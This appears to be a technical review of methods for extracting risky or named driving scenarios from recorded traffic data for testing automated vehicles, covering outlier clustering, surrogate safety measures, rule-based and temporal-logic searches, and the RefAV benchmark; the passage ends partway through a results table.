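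L(x, y) = D(x, y) + min{ L(x − 1, y), L(x, y − 1), L(x − 1, y − 1) }.

The top left cell has a total distance of 1. Moving right from there gives 1 + 4 = 5, and moving down gives 1 + 2 = 3. The middle right cell gets its smallest total from the diagonal move, 1 + 1 = 2. The bottom left cell has a total of 3 + 5 = 8. The bottom right cell can be reached from cells with totals of 2, 3 and 8, so its smallest total is 2 + 1 = 3. The path with the smallest total therefore matches the first frames of A and B with each other, and both later frames of A with the second frame of B. Dividing this total by the length of the longer scenario, which is 3 frames, gives a normalised distance of 1.

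Warping ignores some differences in timing. If two scenarios pass through the same states, but one stays in each state three times as long, the distance between them is zero. This is useful for recognising the same manoeuvre at different paces, but less useful when the danger depends on how suddenly something happened.

Dividing by length also makes a short emergency count for less in a longer scenario. Suppose two scenarios match except for one second, during which the distance between frames is 15. The normalised distance is 5 if both scenarios last three seconds, but only 1 if both last fifteen. Putze and colleagues also use the discrete Fréchet distance, which takes the largest mismatch along the path instead of the sum and would be 15 in both cases.

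Some evidence suggests that peaks are a better guide than averages. Lyu, Fu and Bayen (2026), in *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection in Multi-Agent Trajectory Prediction via Transformer-Based Models*, trained a model to predict how vehicles on an American motorway would move over the next 2.5 seconds, and treated large prediction errors as signs of abnormal driving. The correlation with a scene's lowest TTC was −0.235 when they scored the scene by its largest error, and −0.085 when they used its average error. A negative correlation is expected, since a low TTC means danger, but even the stronger one is weak.

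### Outliers as a definition of extreme

VistaScenario finds the outliers with DBSCAN, a standard clustering method that takes two settings, a radius and a minimum number of neighbours. A scenario with enough others within the radius belongs to a dense group, and the group grows by adding its members' neighbours. DBSCAN labels the remaining scenarios as noise, and VistaScenario takes these as the outliers.

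This is an unusual way to define an extreme scenario. *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2021), a review of 86 papers, defines a critical scenario by its potential to cause harm, which DBSCAN does not measure. Chang and colleagues link outliers to harm by arguing that most driving is fairly safe, so the few scenarios far from the bulk must be the riskier ones.

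Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison-Based Ordinal Learning for Proactive Driving Risk Assessment*, point out that rare states are not necessarily dangerous and that common ones can be. In a recording of a traffic jam, a driver who leaves a very large gap may be an outlier without being in danger. If half the drivers on a motorway tailgate, tailgating forms a dense group, and the program treats it as normal. The distance measures how much two scenarios differ, not which is more dangerous, so the clustering cannot separate unusually dangerous scenarios from unusually safe ones.

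A search for unusual scenarios can also pick up recording errors. *HERMES* (2026), a study of conflicts at junctions with traffic lights, warns that errors from hidden vehicles, jitter in measured positions and mix-ups between vehicles can pass directly into risk measures. Because the Graph-DTW feature divides by distance, it is most sensitive to such errors when vehicles are close. If a 2-metre gap is recorded as 1.5 metres, all three parts of the feature are a third too large. Lyu and colleagues discarded scenes in which a vehicle jumped more than 10 metres between frames, but smaller errors would pass that filter.

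The number of scenarios classed as extreme also depends on settings the user chooses, so it doesn't measure how much of the traffic is extreme. A smaller DBSCAN radius leaves more scenarios outside the groups, and Putze and colleagues note that the user has to supply the radius in advance. Lyu and colleagues instead used Isolation Forest, where the user sets the expected share of outliers directly, and chose 15%.

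Comparing every pair is also slow. One comparison took between 0.036 and 0.078 seconds on the group's desktop machine. At 0.063 seconds per comparison, the figure for junctions, comparing every pair among 1,000 scenarios of one type would take about nine hours, and among 100,000 it would take ten years. More processors would help, but some common shortcuts for finding neighbours may not work, because they rely on the triangle inequality (the distance from A to C is never greater than the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C), which distances based on time warping can violate.

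### How far it agrees with TTC

Chang and colleagues compared Graph-DTW with two simpler ways of choosing extreme scenarios. One was a TTC threshold of 1.0 second on motorways and ramps and 0.5 seconds at urban junctions. The other was plain time warping, which used the same risk feature without the trees and filled in zeros for missing vehicles. Of all the scenarios that any of the three methods flagged, over 70% were common to the methods, and Graph-DTW alone found 6% to 11%.

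The overlap is weaker evidence than it looks, because the group chose the settings that maximized it. Plain time warping and Graph-DTW also use the same risk feature, so they were likely to agree. Still, the agreement isn't due to chance. If each of three methods flagged a random quarter of the scenarios, all three would agree on less than 3% of the pool. Graph-DTW finds many of the scenarios that TTC finds, at least with favourable settings.

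The scenarios that only Graph-DTW found are the reason to use a more complicated method. Most involve drivers who take the right of way from someone else at low speed. In one merging example, a car pushes into a very tight space although the car behind could more easily have gone first, and the other driver gives way. In another example, at a junction, two drivers yield to an aggressive third.

An invented example shows why TTC has trouble with these cases. A car doing 2 m/s squeezes in 2 metres ahead of an ego vehicle doing 3 m/s. The gap is closing at 1 m/s, so TTC is 2 seconds and neither threshold flags it. The risk feature is (1, −0.5, −2.5), which may well stand out among slow merges with more room. A crash at a closing speed of 1 m/s would probably do little damage, so "risky" overstates the danger. The case is still worth testing, because an automated vehicle that never yields here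 is a hazard to other traffic, but if it always yields it may never get through the merge.

The numbers are small, however. The risky share was 20% to 30% in the complex interactions the group examined. If 250 of 1,000 scenarios (25%) were risky, Graph-DTW alone would have found between 15 and 28 of them. Chang and colleagues say a manual check confirmed the outliers as risky corner cases, but they don't report how many scenarios they checked or how many failed the check, so some of the extra finds may be false alarms.

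A risky share of 20% to 30% also seems too high for scenarios called "extreme". INTERACTION's locations are unusually demanding, and the share was under 10% in simple interactions. But if a quarter of complex interactions qualify, a tester with 100,000 recordings of them still has to run 25,000, most of which are probably situations that ordinary drivers handle every day. A ranking would be more useful than a yes-or-no label, because the tester could start with the most extreme scenarios and stop when time ran out.

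### What TTC overlooks

TTC is a convenient baseline, but not a strong one for merging and crossing traffic, because it works best when one car closes on another in the same lane. *hia-gat* (2026), a study of motorway conflicts, calculates TTC only for such pairs and excludes those closing at less than half a foot per second.

Choosing a threshold is also a problem. *Simulating the Unseen* (2025), a paper on crash prediction, finds no consensus on which TTC values are dangerous, except for very low ones. Many events with a TTC under 1.5 seconds end safely. The paper considers such measures reliable for ranking situations by severity but not for estimating how likely a crash is.

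TTC also considers two vehicles at a time. Lyu and colleagues' method flagged 2,832 scenes on the motorway they studied. Of these, 388 were missed by both a TTC threshold of 1.5 seconds and an outlier search using four physical measurements. In one, the car ahead drifts sideways and the car behind brakes abruptly, although TTC never falls below the threshold. As with Graph-DTW's extra finds, the count doesn't show how many of the 388 were dangerous.

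Post-encroachment time (PET) is better suited to crossing paths and nearly as simple. It is the time between one road user leaving a shared area and the next one entering it. If a turning car clears the ego vehicle's lane 0.8 seconds before the ego vehicle gets there, PET is 0.8 seconds, however slowly both are moving. *PRISA* (2026), a framework for assessing junctions with roadside laser sensors, recommends TTC for following and a predicted form of PET for crossing. *From Roadside Sensing to Risk-Informed Safety Control* (2026) notes in its review of risk measures that ordinary PET is available only once both road users have passed. It therefore can't be used for live warnings, but it can be used to search recordings.

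The VistaScenario experiments did not include PET. At junctions, a simple PET threshold might have caught many of the right-of-way violations that only Graph-DTW found. Without that comparison, it's unclear how much of Graph-DTW's advantage comes from the trees and the warping and how much from the weakness of TTC.

### Newer measures of risk

Newer measures are meant to improve on TTC by learning from data. Jiao, Calvert and colleagues (2026), in *Learning collision risk proactively from naturalistic driving data at scale*, trained a model on normal driving to learn how much space vehicles usually leave each other in given conditions. Their Generalised Surrogate Safety Measure (GSSM) then scores how unusually small the current gap is. This is also outlier detection, but only in one direction, so an unusually large gap does not count as risky.

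Li and colleagues went further and used recorded crashes and near-crashes. Nobody can say that a certain moment had a collision risk of, say, 12%, but it is often clear which of two moments was worse. Their training data therefore consists of pairs. A moment just before a crash ranks above an earlier one, a moment from a crash or near-crash ranks above one from uneventful driving, and a copy of a scene with a smaller gap ranks above the original. The model learns a risk score R for which the probability that moment a is worse than moment b is

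P(a worse than b) = 1 / (1 + e^−(R(a) − R(b))).

They tested this score on two American datasets recorded in ordinary drivers' cars, the 100-Car study and SHRP2. The table shows average false-alarm rates, calculated from their published results, when the threshold is low enough to catch at least 90% of the dangerous events.

| Measure | What it calculates | False alarms, 100-Car | False alarms, SHRP2 |
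|---|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional TTC | Seconds to contact at constant velocity, including sideways movement | 20% | 48% |
| Time Advantage | Seconds between two road users passing the same point | 16% | 56% |
| Emergency Index | Deceleration needed to stay out of the other's way | 16% | 55% |
| GSSM | How unusually small the gap is for the conditions | 17% | 24% |
| Li and colleagues' score | Learned ranking of moments by danger | 3% | 14% |

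The first three measures perform respectably on 100-Car but poorly on SHRP2. Two-dimensional TTC did even worse than its 48% indicates, since its precision was zero when it had to catch 80% of the SHRP2 crashes. GSSM did much better on SHRP2, which supports the idea of judging a gap against what is normal in the conditions. The new score had an advantage on 100-Car because it was trained on other events from that dataset. SHRP2 is therefore the fairer test, and the new score still came first there.

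All of these false-alarm rates may be lower than they would be in a search of ordinary traffic. In the 100-Car data, Li and colleagues excluded any safe sequence with braking or acceleration above 1.5 m/s², to avoid including hidden dangers. That also removed harmless hard braking, which a risk measure is likely to classify as dangerous. The measures were also evaluated as warning systems rather than as tools for choosing tests. Some false alarms are acceptable in a test collection, because an unnecessary simulation only uses computing time.

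Graph-DTW could use these newer measures. Chang and colleagues describe both the distance and the risk feature as replaceable, so a learned risk score could take the place of the three numbers at each node. The tree would still show who interacts with whom, and the score would tie the comparison more closely to actual crashes.

### The trajectory-prediction experiment

To show that the extreme scenarios are useful, Chang and colleagues used them to train a model that predicts where vehicles will go. The model received three seconds of movement from INTERACTION's merging recordings and predicted the next three. The dataset had over 20,000 samples, with about one extreme sample for every five normal ones and one test sample for every four training samples.

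The group trained the model in four ways. One gave every sample equal weight, and the others gave extra weight to extreme samples chosen by TTC, plain time warping or Graph-DTW. The group measured the distance between the predicted and actual positions, both on average and at the end of the three seconds. Extra weight on extreme samples made these errors fall faster during training, and the Graph-DTW samples gave the fastest improvement and the best results. The group also trained with equal weights for ten rounds before switching to the Graph-DTW weights, and reports that this improved the model too.

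The comparison with TTC is reasonably fair because all three selections received extra weight. But the paper presents the results as curves and doesn't state the size of the gain in its text, so it is hard to judge whether the difference matters in practice. The paper also didn't test giving extra weight to a random selection of the same size, which would have shown how much of the benefit came from choosing extreme samples.

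More importantly, the experiment tested a prediction model, not a driving system. Samples that help a model learn to predict merging traffic are not necessarily the ones in which an automated vehicle would crash. The selection didn't involve a driving system either, so it could not identify corner cases, although Chang and colleagues use that term almost interchangeably with "extreme scenario". A more direct test would run the same driving software in a simulator on the Graph-DTW outliers, an equal number of scenarios chosen by TTC or PET, and a random sample, then compare the number of failures in each.

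## Finding named scenarios with written rules: tags and temporal logic

Graph-DTW searches for scenarios that are unusual for their type, without anyone having to describe them first. But engineers can often name a scenario and want every recorded example of it. For instance, to see how an automated lane-keeping system would perform under the cut-in rule in UN Regulation No. 157, they need real cut-ins, with their speeds and gaps. Usually, a person writes a rule that defines the scenario, and a program applies it to the whole recording. Roßberg and colleagues note that such rules remain widespread partly because they are easy to scale up.

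### Tags first, scenarios second

*Real-World Scenario Mining for the Assessment of Automated Vehicles* (de Gelder, Manders and colleagues, 2020) describes a two-step method from TNO, the Dutch institute for applied research. A program first tags each vehicle in the recording with its activities, such as "braking" or "changing lane left", for as long as they apply. It then searches the tags for the combination that defines a scenario. Different scenarios can use the same tags, so the program has to identify a lead vehicle only once, even though many scenarios involve one.

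Each tag needs its own small algorithm. To tag acceleration, the program compares the car's speed with its lowest speed in the previous second, because with a simple threshold on measured acceleration, sensor noise would switch the tag on and off. Acceleration starts when the speed has risen by 0.1 m/s, provided that it does not dip again straight afterwards and rises by more than 1 m/s in all. The program also removes any stretch of steady driving shorter than four seconds and joins the activities on either side.

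The program detects the ego vehicle's lane changes from the distances to the lane lines, measured by camera. When the car crosses the line on its left, that line becomes its right-hand line and the next one over becomes its left, so both distances jump by roughly the width of a lane. A jump of more than 1 metre counts as a lane change. The program then searches backwards and forwards for the moments when the sideways movement was slower than 0.25 m/s, and takes these as the start and end of the lane change. The lead vehicle is the nearest one ahead in the ego vehicle's lane, as long as it is within a set number of seconds' driving.

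With these tags, a cut-in takes two steps, which de Gelder and colleagues call items:

| | First item | Second item |
|---|---|---|
| Other vehicle | Changing lane, left or right; not yet the lead vehicle | Changing lane, left or right; now the lead vehicle |
| Ego vehicle | Following its lane | Following its lane |
| Road | Motorway | Motorway |

All the tags in an item must apply at the same instant, and the second item must come immediately after the first. The same two items in reverse order would describe a lead vehicle leaving the lane, so an engineer can define that scenario too without writing new detection code.

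The group tested the method on four hours of driving, mostly on motorways, in a car with three radars and a camera. The program found 33 of the 36 cut-ins and reported three that had not happened. Its recall (the share of real cut-ins it found), precision (the share of its reports that were real) and F1 score (the harmonic mean of the two) were therefore all 92%. For a second scenario, "overtaking before lane change", it found 18 of 19 and reported no false ones.

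With only 36 cut-ins, the true recall could plausibly lie between 78% and 97%. De Gelder and colleagues trace all the errors to the measurements. Poor lane-line measurements caused the three false cut-ins. Of the four cut-ins that the program missed, one involved a car hidden behind another vehicle, and three involved cars emerging from the sensors' blind spots to the left and right of the ego vehicle. The tightest cut-ins begin in those areas, so the method may be more likely to miss the cut-ins that testers most want.

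### Pedestrians, cyclists and the Waymo data

Tags for motorway driving are of little use at city junctions. In *Scenario Extraction from a Large Real-World Dataset* (2023), Guo, Muñoz Sánchez and colleagues at TNO and Eindhoven University of Technology extended the method to the Waymo Open Motion Dataset. Their program fills gaps in the tracks, smooths the speeds and then assigns three classes of tags.

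| Class of tag | Tags | Example of a rule |
|---|---|---|
| What a road user is doing | Accelerating, decelerating, cruising, standing still, reversing; turning left, turning right, going straight | A turn has to change the heading by more than 45° |
| How a road user relates to part of the road, such as a crossing | Approaching, entering, staying, leaving | A pedestrian is "approaching" a crossing if their present speed and rate of turn would take them onto it within 3 seconds |
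| How two road users relate to each other | Close proximity, estimated collision | "Estimated collision" applies if the two would overlap within 5 seconds at their present speeds and rates of turn |

Two road users are in "close proximity" if the boxes around them overlap after the program doubles each box's length and width. A vehicle counts as passing a cyclist when both are moving straight ahead in the same direction, in close proximity, with the cyclist to the vehicle's left or right.

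The "estimated collision" tag relies on projected paths, so it can catch some events that VistaScenario would discard, such as a driver drifting towards the ego vehicle's lane and pulling back. However, it also fits many harmless situations, such as a driver about to brake for oncoming traffic, who is on a collision course until the braking begins.

Guo and colleagues first tested the program in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, because there they knew which scenarios had occurred. They simulated three kinds: a vehicle turning left across the path of an oncoming one, a vehicle passing a cyclist closely, and a pedestrian crossing a vehicle's lane on a collision course. In 30 simulations, the program found every scenario and reported no false ones. They then ran it on Waymo's recordings and extracted 215,090 scenarios, of which about 50% were left turns, 12% were cyclist passes and 38%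 were pedestrian crossings. They checked a random sample of 116 and found no mistakes.

Finding no errors in 116 extracted scenarios is good evidence of high precision, but the error rate could still be as high as about 2.5%, or some 5,500 false scenarios. This sample cannot be used to measure recall, because it excludes any scenarios the program missed. Only the simulations tested recall, and simulated road users do not disappear behind lorries unless the simulation includes a sensor model. The TNO study suggests that hidden vehicles are the main cause of misses, so recall on Waymo's recordings is probably below 100%, by an unknown amount.

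The 215,090 scenarios are also not all dangerous. The rules describe everyday left turns and crossings as well as near misses, so a tester would still have to rank the scenarios by risk. The labels are still useful for comparing models. Guo and colleagues give the example of two prediction models, one better at left turns and the other better at cyclists. The first would look better on average over this dataset only because left turns are more common, but the second might be the better choice for a city with many cyclists.

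### Overlapping scenarios and a shared vocabulary

TNO uses tags in its scenario database, StreetWise. De Gelder, Op den Camp and colleagues (2024) describe the current version in *Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems*. The tags now form trees, in which "driving forward" includes "accelerating", "keeping speed" and "decelerating", so users can search as broadly or as specifically as they like.

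VistaScenario cuts a drive into consecutive atomic scenarios, whereas StreetWise lets scenarios overlap. If a car overtakes the ego vehicle in a tunnel, StreetWise can store the event as five scenarios: the other car pulls out from behind, it overtakes, the ego vehicle drives through a tunnel, the other car cuts in, and the gap between them grows. Allowing overlap avoids the awkward cuts that VistaScenario makes when one interaction ends in the middle of another. But the number of scenarios in such a database depends partly on how many kinds of scenario people have named, so a large total doesn't necessarily mean that much driving was recorded.

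TNO also led the development of ISO 34504, an international standard for categorising test scenarios by tags. TNO's *New ISO 34504 provides guidance for safety assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2024) explains that the standard deliberately leaves some thresholds open. For example, it includes a tag for a vehicle moving faster than another but doesn't define how much faster, because the difference that matters depends on the circumstances. This is reasonable for a vocabulary, but it means two companies could apply the same tag to the same recording and get different counts.

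Storing the thresholds with each scenario matters more once people combine databases. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (Op den Camp and de Gelder, 2025) describes European projects that let a user search several databases through one access point, although each has its own structure and format. Without the thresholds, a search for "cut-in" would return scenarios that fit different definitions of the term.

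### Scene graphs built from camera images

Tracks don't show whether a school bus has its stop sign out or whether the road is wet, so Ramdhan and colleagues apply written rules to camera images. Their method turns each video frame into a scene graph, much like the semantic graphs in VistaScenario. A person writes the scenario as a logical formula, and a program called a model checker finds the sequences of graphs that satisfy it.

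The group built its initial, crude graphs with RoadScene2Vec, an open-source program that detects objects in the image and estimates where they are on the road. The program assumes the camera always points at the same angle, so a bump that tips the car forward shifts every estimated position. It also assumes every road has three lanes with the ego vehicle in the middle one, sorts distances into broad bands such as 18 to 30 metres, and ignores which way other vehicles are facing.

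Ramdhan and colleagues improved the graphs in four ways. They added a tracker so that a car keeps the same label from frame to frame. They replaced the estimated positions and speeds with those in Argoverse 2's track annotations. They also replaced the three imaginary lanes with the lanes on Argoverse 2's maps. Finally, they used a multimodal language model, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, to describe the weather, the road surface and the stop signs on school buses. In a check against human labels, the model had an F1 score of 0.94 for weather and 0.98 for road surface.

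The language model's output might vary between runs, but the program stores it in the graphs before any search begins. Two people who search the same stored graphs with the same formula will therefore get the same results, though they might not if each generated the graphs separately.

### Writing a cut-in as a formula

A scene graph describes only one moment, so the formula must also express the order of events. Linear temporal logic does this by adding four operators to "and", "or" and "not": "next", "globally" (in every frame from now on), "eventually" (in at least one frame from now on) and "until". "A until B" means that B becomes true at some point and that A is true in every frame before then. *STADA* (2026), a paper on generating tests for driving software, gives the example of a stop sign. The graph shows that the sign controls the ego vehicle's lane, and the temporal logic expresses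 the sequence of stopping, waiting and driving on when the way is clear.

For a cut-in from the right, Ramdhan and colleagues turn the three stages of the abstract cut-in described earlier into statements about one other car:

- φ₁: the car is in the lane to the right, heading the same way, within a distance d of the ego vehicle, which is moving.
- φ₂: the car is in the ego vehicle's lane, ahead and to the side.
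- φ₃: the car is in the ego vehicle's lane, directly ahead and within distance d.

Each statement combines several atomic functions, small programs that test for one simple fact, such as "is moving". In words, a cut-in happens if the car is in the right-hand lane and stays there until it is partly in front, then remains partly in front until it is directly ahead and close, and eventually stops being directly ahead and close. With U for "until", F for "eventually", ∧ for "and" and ¬ for "not", this becomes

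φ₁ ∧ (φ₁ U (φ₂ ∧ (φ₂ U (φ₃ ∧ F ¬φ₃)))).

To find only cut-ins in snow, the user adds "∧ snowy" at the end. A similar addition restricts the search to cars that brake harder than a chosen limit.

Because the formula is explicit, its departures from the intended meaning are easy to see. The group describes a car that cuts in aggressively and nearly causes a collision, but the formula contains no speed or TTC, so a courteous lane change within distance d also satisfies it. The last part, F ¬φ₃, requires the scenario to end. Read literally, it excludes a cut-in if the other car is still close ahead when the 15-second log ends.

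The formula also differs from TNO's definition, in which a cut-in covers only the lane change. The McMaster version begins while the car is still in the next lane and lasts as long as the car stays close in front of the ego vehicle, so the extracted cut-ins have a median length of 8 seconds. TNO also requires a motorway and an ego vehicle that keeps to its lane, which the McMaster formula does not. Comparing cut-ins per hour between the two systems would be meaningless without first rewriting one of the rules.

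### Results on 850 driving logs

The group ran its searches on 850 logs from Argoverse 2. A result counted as correct if it covered at least half of the scenario's duration and identified the right vehicle. The table gives the F1 scores for increasingly detailed graphs. The last column gives the scores when any vehicle is accepted.

| Scenario (number in the benchmark) | Camera and tracker | With positions and speeds | With maps as well | With maps, any vehicle accepted |
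|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cut-in from the right (64) | 0.327 | 0.813 | 0.855 | 0.855 |
| Following within 30 m (1,370) | 0.238 | 0.423 | 0.607 | 0.802 |
| Following within 60 m (1,948) | 0.259 | 0.389 | 0.552 | 0.827 |
| School bus in view (54) | 0.721 | – | – | – |
| School bus stopped with its sign out (7) | 0.400 | – | – | – |

With camera data alone, the program found 18 of the 64 cut-ins and reported 28 false ones. With positions and speeds, it found 50 and reported 9 false ones. Adding maps reduced the false reports to 3, but the program still missed the other 14 cut-ins.

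No school bus in the 850 logs extended its stop sign, so the group added seven dashcam clips from the internet. They chose steady videos where a person could clearly see the sign, which makes the test easier than ordinary driving. By the same arithmetic, the program correctly located 4 of the 7 stops and reported 9 false ones. One more or one fewer correct detection would change the recall by 14 percentage points, so the score of 0.400 is only a rough indication.

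The results look much better when the program only has to identify which clips contain such a bus. It flagged all seven, along with seven of the other 850 clips. Ramdhan and colleagues report this as a balanced accuracy of 0.996, the average of the success rates on clips with and without the scenario. When a scenario is rare, balanced accuracy can be nearly perfect even if precision is 50%, meaning that half of the flagged clips are false alarms, as they were here. The search would still save work, because a person could check 14 clips instead of 857.

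Some of the bus errors occurred because the language model was shown one frame at a time, so it could not detect a sign swinging out or children getting off. It also confused a visible sign with an extended one, for example when the bus stood at right angles to the ego vehicle. Changing the instructions did not solve this confusion.

### Broken tracks and the wrong vehicle

All three statements in the cut-in formula have to be true of the same car. If the tracker loses the car for a moment and gives it a new label when it reappears, the program treats it as two cars. In the invented example below, that happens just as the car finishes its lane change.

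| Time | Where the car is | Tracker's label | True statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–3 s | Right-hand lane, close by | car_4 | φ₁ |
| 3–5 s | Ego lane, ahead and to the side | car_4 | φ₂ |
| 5–9 s | Directly ahead, 15 m away | car_9 | φ₃ |
| After 9 s | Far ahead | car_9 | None |

The car would satisfy the formula if it kept one label throughout. But car_4 never gets directly ahead, and car_9 is never in the right-hand lane. The program therefore finds no cut-in, even though every statement is true of the car at the right time.

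This is common. Of the 4,494 Argoverse tracks that the group compared with its own, 34.1% had broken into two or more pieces, and the average was 1.587 pieces per track. On average, the longest piece covered 63.6% of the time that the road user was in the camera's view. Long scenarios with several stages are affected most because the tracker has more time to fail.

The opposite error is to find the scenario at the right time but attribute it to the wrong vehicle. Ramdhan and colleagues saw this mostly in dense traffic and on streets lined with parked cars. It explains much of the poor performance on car-following, where the 60-metre score rises from 0.552 to 0.827 if detections count regardless of which vehicle they name. Scoring this way made no difference for cut-ins. The error is tolerable when counting how often cars follow each other, but it would spoil a simulated test, because the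 speeds and gaps would come from a car that was not involved.

Other rule-based searches have the same weakness. In *RefAV*, Davidson, Ramanan and Peri (2025) tested RefProg, which uses a language model to write the rules. With the dataset's annotated tracks, RefProg scored 64.8 out of 100 for picking out the right road users at the right times. With tracks from the best automatic tracker, it scored 50.1, a gap that better logic would not close.

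### Agreement with another set of rules

Argoverse 2 has no cut-in labels, so the McMaster group created its benchmark with a second program that applied the same definitions directly to the annotated tracks and the maps. The group checked 30 of the second program's following and cut-in scenarios by hand. The F1 of 0.855 therefore measures how well the two programs agree, as the paper acknowledges, and any fault in the definition of a cut-in affects both equally.

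The rise from 0.327 to 0.855 also needs careful interpretation, because the positions, speeds and lanes that improved the graphs came from the same annotations and maps that the benchmark used. The two programs were bound to agree more as they shared more data. The camera-only score is the more realistic guide to ordinary dashcam footage, which has no annotations, and Ramdhan and colleagues concede that graphs from vision alone are currently too noisy for reliable extraction. TNO's 92% came from a comparison with manually labelled driving, which is a stronger test of whether the rule matches what people mean by a cut-in, though the set of roads was smaller and easier.

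For the school bus scenario, the group did use human labels. The tracks contain no stop signs, so no track-based rule could have served as a benchmark. This is the scenario where the method offers something new, but it also has the weakest score and the fewest examples.

### Only what somebody thought to define

A written rule has practical advantages that an F1 score doesn't measure. An assessor can read it, disagree with it and rerun it. When the McMaster program makes a mistake, its output shows which statement was true in which frame, so an engineer can tell whether the error came from the graph, an atomic function or the formula. It is much harder to explain why an outlier search such as Graph-DTW counted one scenario as extreme but not a similar one.

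The same rule can sometimes serve for both searching and testing. In *Querying Labeled Time Series Data with Scenario Programs*, Kim, Shanker and colleagues (2025) search recordings with programs written in Scenic, a language engineers already use to generate simulated scenarios. One program describes a car that follows its lane and changes lane when it comes within a certain distance (between 1 and 15 metres) of a stationary car ahead. A recording matches if its opening scene fits the program and every road user then does something the program allows. If a driving system crashes in such a simulation, its developers can search real recordings for the same scenario and check whether the system also fails on real sensor data. A failure there would show that the problem is not caused only by the simulator.

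Kim and colleagues prove that their search returns only true matches if the labels are correct. They also let a recording carry several possible labels when it is unclear what a driver was doing, which is a sensible way to make strict rules less brittle. In their tests, the search was more accurate than the leading commercial vision-language models of the time and orders of magnitude faster.

Ramdhan and colleagues describe writing good rules as labour-intensive and error-prone, often requiring many rounds of refinement against an existing example. This makes it hard to write rules for rare scenarios, which may have no recorded example. Searching with rules can at least reveal such gaps in the data. The McMaster search found 55 cut-ins from the right, of which seven were on wet roads and none were in snow. The absence of snowy cut-ins is not conclusive, because the program missed 14 of the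 64 cut-ins in the benchmark and might well have missed a snowy one too if the logs had contained only one.

Refining the rules does not help find a scenario that nobody has named. TNO says that choosing the right categories is still an open problem, and describes a trade-off between keeping their number manageable and including every detail that matters to the system. In their 2024 report, de Gelder and colleagues acknowledge that real operating conditions typically include scenarios that are unknown beforehand, and they expect monitoring after deployment to reveal some that the original assessment missed. The school-bus formula, for example, is only one line long, but somebody had to realise that the position of a small sign on the side of a bus was worth searching for, and the McMaster group cites a federal investigation that had already begun.

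## Finding scenarios from a written description: the RefAV benchmark

A language model can write the search rule in place of an engineer. The engineer still has to think of the scenario, but can describe it in a sentence, such as "vehicle making left turn through ego-vehicle's path while it is raining", instead of in temporal logic. The model turns the sentence into a program that searches the recordings. Davidson and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University built the RefAV benchmark to measure how well this works. Their own method, RefProg, is the baseline for later systems.

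The official Argoverse task page, *Scenario Mining*, sets three tasks for each sentence and driving log. A system must decide whether the scenario occurs in the log, find when it starts and ends, and track the road users involved. The system labels the road users that the sentence is about as "referred" and those they interact with as "related". In the left-turn example, the turning car is the referred object and the ego vehicle is a related one. The main score counts only referred objects, and by default only those within 50 metres of the ego vehicle.

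### Ten thousand queries from 28 functions

RefAV uses the 1,000 logs of Argoverse 2, about four hours of driving. nuPlan, a benchmark for planning software, lists 80 kinds of scenario relevant to safe planning, and Davidson and colleagues wrote 28 atomic functions based on that list. Some functions test what a road user is doing, such as turning or accelerating. Others test relations, such as being in the same lane, and others combine results with "and", "or" and "not".

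A language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then combined these functions into new programs and described each program in a sentence. The group ran the programs on Argoverse 2's annotated tracks and found over 50,000 matches between descriptions and logs. The group kept 8,000 varied matches and added 2,000 pairs in which the described scenario does not occur. A "query" in RefAV is a description paired with a log, and the 10,000 queries contain only 407 different descriptions.

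The automatic process succeeded about 70% of the time, so people watched the clips and corrected the code. Each check took about three minutes, for a total of 200 hours. The group also labelled weather and lighting by hand, along with 120 queries about interactions that the functions could not easily express.

This way of building the benchmark favours RefProg. Nearly 99% of the correct answers came from programs made of the same 28 functions that RefProg uses, so a correct program usually exists. An engineer's own questions might not fit the functions so well. Davidson and colleagues also tested RefProg on nuPrompt, a set of descriptions for another driving dataset. With the same object detector, it scored 0.265 on a standard tracking measure, against 0.259 for the best earlier system, which had trained on that dataset. This is encouraging, but nuPrompt mostly covers simpler properties,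 such as a car's colour, and barely tests complicated interactions.

### From a sentence to a program

RefProg has two separate parts, which meet only at the end.

1. **Tracking.** An existing tracker turns the camera and laser data into tracks. RefProg drops the least certain ones.
2. **Writing.** A language model receives the description, the list of functions with instructions for each, the object categories and some example programs. It returns a short program.
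3. **Filtering.** RefProg runs the program on the tracks and keeps the road users and moments that satisfy it.
4. **Tidying.** RefProg removes relations between road users more than 50 metres apart and extends very short detections to 1.5 seconds, which reduces flicker.

For the left-turn query, a simplified program might look like this:

```
vehicles = get_objects("VEHICLE")
ego      = get_objects("EGO_VEHICLE")
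turners  = turning(vehicles, direction = "left")
crossers = reverse_relationship(being_crossed_by)(
               ego, turners, forward_limit = 25 m)
output(crossers)
```

The third line keeps vehicles only while they are turning left. The function `being_crossed_by` draws an imaginary line forwards from the ego vehicle and checks whether the centre of another vehicle passes over it. On its own, it would return the ego vehicle, the one being crossed, so `reverse_relationship` makes it return the turning vehicle instead.

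The 25-metre limit matters because the line is only 10 metres long by default. A car crossing a wide junction 15 metres ahead would not count unless the language model lengthened the line. The method still relies on the kind of thresholds that make hand-written rules fragile, but the language model now sets them.

The program also does not check for rain, since none of the 28 functions does. Davidson and colleagues name weather and lighting as typical sources of failure. They note that one can always add functions but do not consider this scalable.

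### How the score works

The main score, HOTA-Temporal, compares the road users and moments that a system marked with the correct ones. Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *AutoMine Solution for AV2 2026 Scenario Mining Challenge*, give the formula:

HOTA = √(detection accuracy × association accuracy).

Detection accuracy is the number of correct detections divided by the total of correct, missed and false ones. Association accuracy measures how consistently each road user keeps one label. The final score is the average of the formula's results at 19 levels of strictness about position, usually shown on a scale from 0 to 100.

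Suppose a car's left turn lasts four seconds and the evaluation checks two moments per second. A system that picks the right car but marks six seconds gets eight correct detections and four false ones. Detection accuracy and association accuracy are both 8/12, so the score is 67. If the timing is correct but the tracker gives the car a new label halfway through, detection accuracy is 1 and association accuracy is 0.5, for a score of 71. If the only error is that the car's position is 1 metre off throughout, the answer passes about half of the strictness levels and scores roughly 50. Choosing the wrong car usually scores zero.

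A system with a score of 50 may therefore have found most of the scenarios, not just half, but marked them imprecisely.

### Tracking errors and language errors in 2025

The table gives HOTA-Temporal scores from Davidson and colleagues' tests and from their 2025 challenge. The "annotated tracks" were labelled by people, and the benchmark treats them as perfect.

| Method | Automatic tracks | Annotated tracks |
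|---|---|---|
| Mark every road user at every moment | – | 13.3 |
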